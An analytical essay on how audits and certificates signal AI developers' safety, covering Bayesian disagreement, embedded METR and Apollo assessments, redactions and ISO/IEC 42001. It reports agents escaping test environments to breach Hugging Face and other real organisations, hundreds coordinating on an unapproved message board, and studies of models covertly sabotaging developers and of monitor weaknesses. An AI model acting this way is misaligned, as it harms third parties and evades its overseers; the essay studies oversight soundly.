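Doubts about how hard the tests really are can also make two observers disagree permanently. Suppose a developer passes 70% of several hundred tests, which is too few for a good developer and too many for a bad one if the tests are as advertised. Either the developer is good and the tests are harsher than advertised, or it is bad and they are more lenient. Both observers start with a 0.5 probability that the developer is good, but one thinks harsher tests are ten times as likely as more lenient ones, and the other thinks the reverse. The first ends at 0.91 and the second at 0.09, and another thousand tests with the same pass rate won't bring them any closer. They end just as far apart whether they initially put the chance of misleading tests at one in a hundred or one in a million, as long as their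 ratios stay at ten to one in opposite directions.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a stronger result. In any standard model where two people would eventually agree, a vanishingly small amount of doubt about the signals can make each person almost certain that their beliefs will end up significantly different. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to. This undermines the usual justification for common priors, which is that people with long shared experience will have converged.

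The theorem shows that only some small doubts have this effect. In one standard example, agreement breaks down if the probability people assign to surprising pass rates falls slowly as the rates get more surprising, and survives if it falls quickly, as it does under a bell curve. Nobody knows which case describes how people think about AI evaluations. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that opinions can converge for a long time before they diverge, so a few years of narrowing disagreement wouldn't prove that people had reached a common view.

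### Whether the developer knows its own quality

Most of the signalling models also assume that the firm knows its own quality, so its decision to apply for certification or abstain can reveal something. If the firm knows no more than its audience, neither choice reveals anything about quality. Buyers then learn only from the certification result, and they have no reason to penalize a firm for not applying.

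Events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on this assumption. From 11 to 13 July, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

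On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The disclosure date doesn't show when Anthropic noticed the breaches, but it would presumably have stopped the tests if it had known in April that they were reaching real systems.

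OpenAI didn't know its own type on the narrow question of whether its agents would stay inside their test environment, and the victim saw the damage before OpenAI knew it was responsible. If OpenAI had volunteered for a containment audit in June, the public could have learned from that decision that the company was confident, and perhaps that it cared about containment, but not that its containment worked. The auditor's findings could have informed both the public and OpenAI.

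Developers still know something about themselves. A company knows how many people work on security, how much testing it has done and which warnings it has ignored, even if it doesn't know what the testing missed. Incidents are also a biased sample, because nobody hears about the occasions when a developer correctly judged that its safeguards would hold. Realistically, developers have partial knowledge, which puts them between the models in which firms know everything and those in which they know nothing.

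The 2020 draft of *Information Validates the Prior* finds that when testing is voluntary and firms are only partly informed about their own quality, a more informative test attracts fewer applicants. A simple example shows why. Suppose each firm has a private estimate of its chance of being good, and these estimates are accurate on average and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Customers see which firms apply and the results, and pay $100 times the probability they assign to the firm being good.

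| Fee | Share that apply for the running test | Share that apply for a test that never errs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | 80% |
| $35 | 78% | 30% |

The firm that is only just willing to apply is the least confident applicant. Customers first judge it by the average of all applicants, which is higher than its own estimate of itself. A better test can be expected to lower their judgment towards the firm's own estimate, so the firm drops out. With an error-free test and a $35 fee, the least confident applicant gives itself a 70% chance of being good, and applying is enough to raise customers' belief to 85%. With the running test, applying raises their belief only to 61%.

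An audience that wants to learn from applications should therefore prefer a demanding test, and should not take many applicants as a sign that the test is good. But this assumes that firms' private estimates are accurate on average. If developers overrate their containment, as OpenAI apparently did in July, a demanding test will attract overconfident developers as well as good ones, and the audience will have to wait for the results to tell them apart.

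An incident affects beliefs like a failed test, except that the developer did not choose to be tested. If customers give it the same weight as a failure on the running test, the neutral audience's estimate that the developer is good falls from 0.5 to 0.13, while the developer's estimate of itself falls from 0.9 to 0.56. The gap between the two estimates widens slightly. The developer could then sincerely claim that it is probably still good, and its customers could reasonably disagree.

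### What audiences believe about named developers

To find out how much priors differ, researchers would need to know what different groups believe about particular developers, in a form they can compare with later beliefs. Most available data measure something else.

Jefferson Public Radio reports a survey by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which roughly three quarters of Californians said in the spring of 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced AI models. These answers are compatible with almost any starting belief about any company, because someone could support compulsory testing while distrusting every developer, or while trusting the leading ones and wanting the rest to catch up. Polls about trust in a named company come closer to measuring that belief, but respondents may be thinking of its products, its chief executive or its politics, and "somewhat trust"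 doesn't translate into a probability that the company's safeguards work.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. Because the experts work from a common body of evidence, differences in information are less likely to explain why their grades differ than why opinions differ among the public. That makes the spread in their grades the nearest thing to a measure of differing priors in Harsanyi's sense. But two experts who agree about how likely a company is to cause harm may still give it a C and a D because they have different standards, and the grades alone don't show whether priors or standards differ. The published grade for each company is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

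The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Audiences can use the scores, like test results, to form beliefs about a developer, but the scores don't measure those beliefs. Two audiences could read the same high score differently. One might take openness as a sign of good practice, while the other might note that a company can clearly describe a weak safeguard.

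A better survey would ask respondents two questions before an evaluation's result is released: how likely the developer is to pass, and how likely it is to be good if it passes. The first question isn't enough, because people with different beliefs can give the same answer. Someone who puts the chance of a pass at 75% may trust both the developer and the test, with a prior of 0.75 and the pass rates of the running example. Or they may have a prior of only 0.33 and think there is an even chance that the test passes everyone. The second question would distinguish these respondents, since the first would put the chance that the developer is good after a pass at 90%, and the other at only 42%. Asking the same people again after the result would show whether they had changed their minds as predicted. Even then, a gap between two groups wouldn't prove that their priors differ in Harsanyi's sense,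 because the groups may have read different things.

Until someone runs such a survey, the case for a common prior about AI developers rests on theory, and it is stronger for some audiences than for others. Procurement officers who read the same reports and buy the same kind of product probably have similar enough starting beliefs for the models to be useful. A developer and its critics don't, and assuming a common prior for them leaves out one of the main reasons a developer might want an audit, which is that it expects the audit to prove its critics wrong.

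Disagreement about the certifier is likely to undermine the models more than disagreement about the developer. If everyone accepts the test, different starting beliefs change how much a certificate is worth, and repeated testing brings those beliefs closer together. If they don't accept it, a developer can be good, know it is good and pass every test, and still fail to convince the people who doubted it.

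## Independent safety assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

People who doubt an evaluator will want to know what the developer let it see and whether it could publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have been negotiating these terms with outside assessors since 2025. At first the assessors commented on documents that a company had written about itself, but by the autumn of 2026 some had company laptops and desks.

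### From reviewing documents to working on site

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. The report covered sabotage, the risk that Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. METR said that much of the evidence was already public. The evidence included test results, a pilot audit of the models' behavior, observations of models in use, and information about safeguards. METR judged whether this evidence supported Anthropic's argument, and warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. In early 2026, METR reviewed a second sabotage report. One of its staff also spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

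Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from the cases noted in the report.

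METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research. The danger is that models could improve faster than anyone can make them safe. METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

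OpenAI allowed outside evaluators in later and on stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators have not verified this. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had.

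The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face was shorter. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong.

### How the two companies' terms compare

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators could check what a company does instead of reading its account of it.

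Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

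The next day, Anthropic announced terms that divide evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and near-employee access. METR is the only evaluator in it, and six of its staff have office space and can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

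Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares them with Anthropic's two best-documented arrangements.

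| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
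| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Lasts six weeks, and results about internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

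Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

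### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could deter the employees with the most worrying information, because the company would know who had come forward.

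Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine based this criticism largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors had published.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected, saying that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know better than most outsiders what an assessor would need to see. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that while at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although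 Altman had already promised them far more.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

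This answers the charge that the assessors will see nothing important, but not the charge that Altman promised more. Unlike the assessors, employees can talk to colleagues without approval and don't leave after six weeks. OpenAI's four assessments also leave out the important task of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, whereas METR can report on Anthropic's practices.

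Anthropic's terms have drawn criticism too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Even if six people report accurately on everything they read, they may miss the most important document.

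### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most substantial finding so far came from a separate project that began before the embedded programme. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November, after its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

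METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR combined this with other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

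METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the causes' effects are additive and Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

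The estimate depends on METR's method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

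Employees reported far larger effects. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes informal Slack polls in which employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had given them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

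METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### How the findings compare with Anthropic's own statements

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public wording was defensible because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too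 low, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

The buyers Grossman describes take "at least six" apples to mean exactly six. They would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as just below 2, because a company at 1.3 would have said something more reassuring. Readers who took the phrase at face value could have imagined a much lower number. METR told them that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

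METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

In September, Anthropic had reported a different measure in a post on the pace of AI development. It said that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Its figure measures who does the work, while METR's measures how fast the models improve, so the two can't be compared directly. But even if Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, most of the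 acceleration would have to come from AI helping people with the rest, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Anthropic's published estimates have risen since then. In September it put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

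### Disagreement over what the result means

METR's staff disagreed. METR wrote that a clear acceleration would have been surprising, because research usually gets harder as it advances and depends on growth in computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they remained very uncertain. METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. It said it might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

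Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that a simple extrapolation suggested AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year.

The writer Ramez Naam, by contrast, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He criticizes those forecasts rather than METR's report, but METR's main measure is also an index of benchmark scores. He used little data from Anthropic because it has released less detail than OpenAI. If he is right, Anthropic could be doubling its pace on well-specified tasks, the only ones METR's conclusion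 covers, while gaining much less on everything else.

### What observers had expected

Few observers published an estimate beforehand. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. In a note published earlier, METR staff argued that AI was plausibly making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, although researcher productivity is a different measure from how fast the models improve.

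Mowshowitz reported that many people now expected faster progress. He changed his own view only slightly, because he had already expected something like this, and he was surprised that METR's staff were surprised. He chose which individual reactions to report, and people who changed their minds are more likely to post about it than people who didn't.

How far someone should revise an estimate depends on how sure they were of it, as with the old and new firms in the inspector example. Two observers might both expect a speedup of 1.2, one nearly certain that it is between 1.1 and 1.3, the other thinking anything from 0.6 to 2.4 is possible. If both accept METR's estimate of 1.9 and its confidence interval, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first should revise their estimate to about 1.24 and the second to about 1.76. Large changes of mind therefore suggest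 that people were not very sure beforehand.

The calculation assumes that observers trust METR's figure as much as METR does. Most of them had no way to check it.

### How redaction weakens the signal

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

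McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible. But rivals most want to know what speeds up Anthropic's research, and outsiders most need the same information to judge the danger, so a company that redacts only trade secrets, in good faith, may still remove the most important evidence.

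How much information readers lose from a redaction depends on whether it hides the verdict or only the evidence. Suppose developers can remove half of their failures on the running test from public reports undetected. Then 95% of good developers and 65% of bad ones have a clean report, so a clean report raises readers' belief that a developer is good from 0.5 to only 0.59, instead of 0.75. Readers would also reach 0.59 if they thought there was an even chance that the test passes everyone. An honest developer's clean report earns less trust too, because readers can't tell that it hid nothing.

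A rule that evaluators must disclose redactions restores some of this value, because a clean report with no redactions again raises belief to 0.75. The effect of a redacted verdict depends on why companies redact. If they hide half of all verdicts for commercial reasons, regardless of the result, a hidden verdict leaves belief at 0.5.

Anthropic's redactions were of the milder kind, because readers could see METR's conclusions, but readers lost the chance to find mistakes. Suppose readers think there is a 40% chance that the evaluator misread the evidence so badly that its verdict is no better than a coin toss. A pass then raises their belief to 0.66. If they could check the evidence and rule out such a mistake, a pass would raise it to 0.75.

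The earlier OpenAI pilot was worse in this respect because its evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo allows this, which is an improvement even if the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic's top tier should also allow much less redaction than the November report had, if Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories it has announced.

### How much assurance these assessments give

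*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how rigorous an audit is. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, with limited access to private information. Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper access and more sustained work. Level 4 is continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. The table gives each assessment a rough grade based on its published terms.

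| Assessment | Basis for the grade | Rough level |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Checks the company's own written argument | 1 |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Two researchers, three weeks, one system | 1 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | 1 |
| OpenAI's four new assessors | Selected models and records, mostly for weeks or months | 1, perhaps 2 for Apollo |
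| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Eleven weeks with company-wide data and interviews | 2 |
| METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic | Near-employee access, with freedom to choose questions | 2, perhaps 3 if it lasts |

None of these assessments comes close to level 4. All rely on the company for data, and METR said that Anthropic had withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive. METR's staff also had no way to know of documents that nobody mentioned to them.

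The grades describe how much the assessor could learn, and the public may be able to learn much less. The November assessment was more rigorous than the February exercise, but its readers saw a smaller share of the evidence.

### Whether criticism makes an evaluator more believable

A published criticism is the best evidence that an evaluator does not pass every developer just to be invited back. Once the evaluator has failed one, readers who had thought there was an even chance that it passed everyone know that the test is genuine. Their confidence in the next developer to pass is then 0.75 instead of 0.59.

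The developer that failed gains much less. Its own reputation has fallen to 0.125, and a later pass raises it only to 0.3. The first company to accept an honest evaluator therefore loses reputation in proving that the evaluator is honest, while other companies that hire it share the benefit.

Anthropic may have avoided most of this harm. In May METR criticised Anthropic's argument, not the safety of its models, so readers had little reason to think much worse of the models. But they learned that METR was willing to criticise its host, which makes its agreement in November that the July models posed little risk more believable. The same report also found that Anthropic's public account had understated the acceleration, a finding Anthropic could not have welcomed.

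An evaluator might still criticise a company's reasoning but hesitate to call a model dangerous. METR depends on developers for access and for free use of their models, although it does not accept payment for its risk assessments. So far neither company has shut it out. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, and OpenAI engaged it again after the Hugging Face report. The three people who lost their jobs after working with METR were OpenAI employees. Their dismissal could make staff less willing to talk to assessors, who would then learn less and find less to criticise.

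### Who volunteered and who stayed silent

If certification substitutes for reputation, little-known developers should be the most eager for it. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which have let in the most outsiders, are two of the best-known AI developers in the world. Being well known doesn't make a developer's internal safety any easier to see, so people may be as uncertain about Anthropic's safety as about a newcomer's. The pattern therefore fits the part of the substitution view about uncertainty over quality, but not the part about weak reputations. Newcomers may also want assessments but be unable to get them, because few organisations can carry them out.

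Countersignalling theory predicts that the developer with the strongest reputation for safety would decline to be assessed. Anthropic has presented itself as safety-focused since its founding, yet it invited evaluators in before OpenAI did. But countersignalling requires outsiders to have an independent record of a firm's quality, and they had none of Anthropic's internal safety.

OpenAI's behaviour fits better with fear of being penalised for having no assessors. Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, soon after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also linked its November agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that mainly wants to avoid that penalty has less reason to offer assessors generous terms, because news stories tend to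 report in the headline that assessors exist and leave the terms for later paragraphs. OpenAI's narrower scopes are consistent with this motive, but also with ordinary caution about a first trial.

The sceptical view applies best to Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own staff and whose work, Mowshowitz said, looked much like a contract for OpenAI. The sceptical view applies less well to Apollo and METR, which have reputations to protect and some freedom to explain what they could not see. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had chosen four good organisations and that the weakness was in the terms.

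Other developers' silence is less informative. News coverage of the autumn programmes describes embedded assessors only at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google and Meta let METR study their internal models earlier in the year, and xAI has given METR access for evaluations. Outsiders also can't tell which of the other developers refused an assessor and which couldn't find one. In the earlier disclosure example, if half of all firms had no evidence to show, about 41% of the firms with evidence could withhold bad results and be mistaken for firms without any. Silence will become more informative if there are enough evaluators for any developer to hire one.

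### Whether the assessments have changed anyone's behaviour

No published measurement shows that these assessments have affected customers, investors, regulators or public trust. The November report appeared as Anthropic was preparing to go public later that month. The Associated Press's account, in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, said the offering could be the largest ever but reported no response from investors.

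Regulators have acted, but in response to incidents. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the Hugging Face attack, which he said was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's report. If Congress did, the redactions would have drawn more attention to the evidence than an ordinary report might have.

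Once Anthropic's shares are trading, researchers could measure how the price moves on the day METR publishes a finding. The price may not rise after a reassuring finding or fall after a worrying one. For example, news that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast could give investors a reason to buy and regulators a reason to intervene.

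## AI certificates, and what happens to the signal when audits become compulsory

Few customers will read a 100-page assessment of an AI developer. A certificate is quicker to check, and AI companies can now get one for how they manage AI and another for the AI agents they sell. Governments have also begun to call for outside audits, and some may soon require them. A requirement would change what customers can learn from a company having been audited.

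### What the certificates check

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To meet it, a company must assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private firms carry out the audits and issue the certificates. A second standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for those firms. In January 2026, Britain's accreditation service approved the first certifier under its scheme.

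The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not the AI itself. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. A developer with weak safeguards could pass if it had sound procedures for reviewing them. Well-managed companies probably do have better safeguards on average, so a pass should still be some evidence of good safeguards, but weaker evidence than a test of them would be. Some large companies also hold the certificate for only part of their AI operations, so customers have to check that it covers the product they want.

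AIUC-1 involves testing the product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data. The AIUC-1 part adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in it.

Frequent retesting limits how out of date a certificate can get. In the earlier model of renewals, if a firm stopped investing on the day it passed, the chance that its quality had dropped would be 12% after three months and 39% after a year. AI companies may update their agents much more often than that.

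But testing an agent reveals little about the company behind it. METR spent eleven weeks trying to find out how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving, which customers could not have learned from such a test. Desai warns that if an assessment leaves out major risks, customers may take its narrow findings as an endorsement of the whole system.

### Who holds them

If the substitution view is right, little-known firms should be the most eager to certify. But CEPA lists AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001, all of them well known. Desai doesn't name any holders of AIUC-1.

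The list is weak evidence against the substitution view. An article about a certificate will naturally mention its best-known holders, and CEPA doesn't say how many small firms have one. Large firms can also spread the cost over more customers. Suppose a certificate costs $50,000 and works like the running test, and customers pay $100 times the probability they assign to the firm being good. A good firm with a prior of 0.5 expects to gain about $19 per customer, so it needs about 2,700 customers to cover the fee. A good firm with a prior of 0.9 expects to gain $2.40 per customer and needs about 21,000. A cloud company with a million customers would certify and a start-up with a thousand would not, even though each of the start-up's customers would learn far more from the certificate.

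Buyers' rules for suppliers could produce the same pattern. If a bank buys only from certified suppliers, a famous supplier needs the certificate as much as an unknown one, and the certificate need not change the bank's opinion of either. Firms kept their ISO 9000 certificates partly for this reason. CEPA says that ISO/IEC 42001 reassures nervous corporate customers, but doesn't say how many insist on it.

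Investors may also start to ask about audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises them to follow up when a company has no audit record. Audiences in the unravelling models respond to missing information with the same suspicion.

In Europe, a certificate of good management won't be enough for some products. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a separate standard for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, and says small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

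### Customers who only partly understand a certificate

A certificate can be accurate and still fail to help a firm if customers don't know what it means. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this problem with two AI providers. Each chooses whether to offer an ordinary model or a reliable one, which makes fewer errors but answers more slowly and costs more to build and run. A provider with a reliable model can then pay for a truthful certificate, after which both providers set their prices. Some users understand the certificate. The others choose only by price, speed and convenience, although they would also benefit from a reliable model.

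Suppose a million users differ in which provider's interface they prefer. If both providers offer ordinary models, each charges $10 and earns $5 million. Reliability is worth $20 to a user, but the reliable model's slower answers reduce its value by $2, and it costs an extra $3 per user to run. A fifth of users would recognise its reliability without a certificate. Spending on certification raises that share, but each further increase costs more than the last.

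If only one provider offers a reliable model, it does best to spend $1.7 million on certification, which raises the share of users who recognise its reliability to 61%. It can then charge about $15, win 62% of users and earn $6 million before the cost of building the model. That is only $1 million more than it would earn with an ordinary model, so if the reliable model costs $3 million to build, neither provider will build it, although users and providers together would be about $4.5 million better off if one did. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If every user could recognise reliability without certification, both providers would build the reliable model.

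The providers in the model have no reputations, but a little-known provider could be represented as one whose reliability fewer users would recognise without a certificate. The table shows what happens to a provider that offers a reliable AI model when its rival doesn't.

| Users who recognise its reliability without a certificate | With the best certificate | Profit added by the certificate | Gain from offering the reliable model, before the cost of building it |
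|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | $1.0 million | −$0.5 million |
| 20% | 61% | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| 40% | 87% | $1.7 million | $2.8 million |

Over this range, the certificate is worth more to the better-known provider, contrary to the substitution view. A provider that users already value can charge more, so it earns more from each extra customer the certificate brings. A completely unknown provider would do better with an ordinary model even if a reliable one were free to build. The benefit of certification peaks when about 59% of users already recognise the provider's reliability, and falls to zero when all of them do. The running test also helped firms in the middle most, but for a different reason.

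This result assumes that a given amount of spending on certification wins over the same number of users for any provider. If users give more attention to the certificate of a provider they have never heard of, the unknown provider could gain more. The model also assumes that when both providers are reliable, neither has a reason to certify, because a certificate wouldn't set it apart. In practice, users might doubt one reliable provider more than the other, and the one they doubted more would have a reason to certify.

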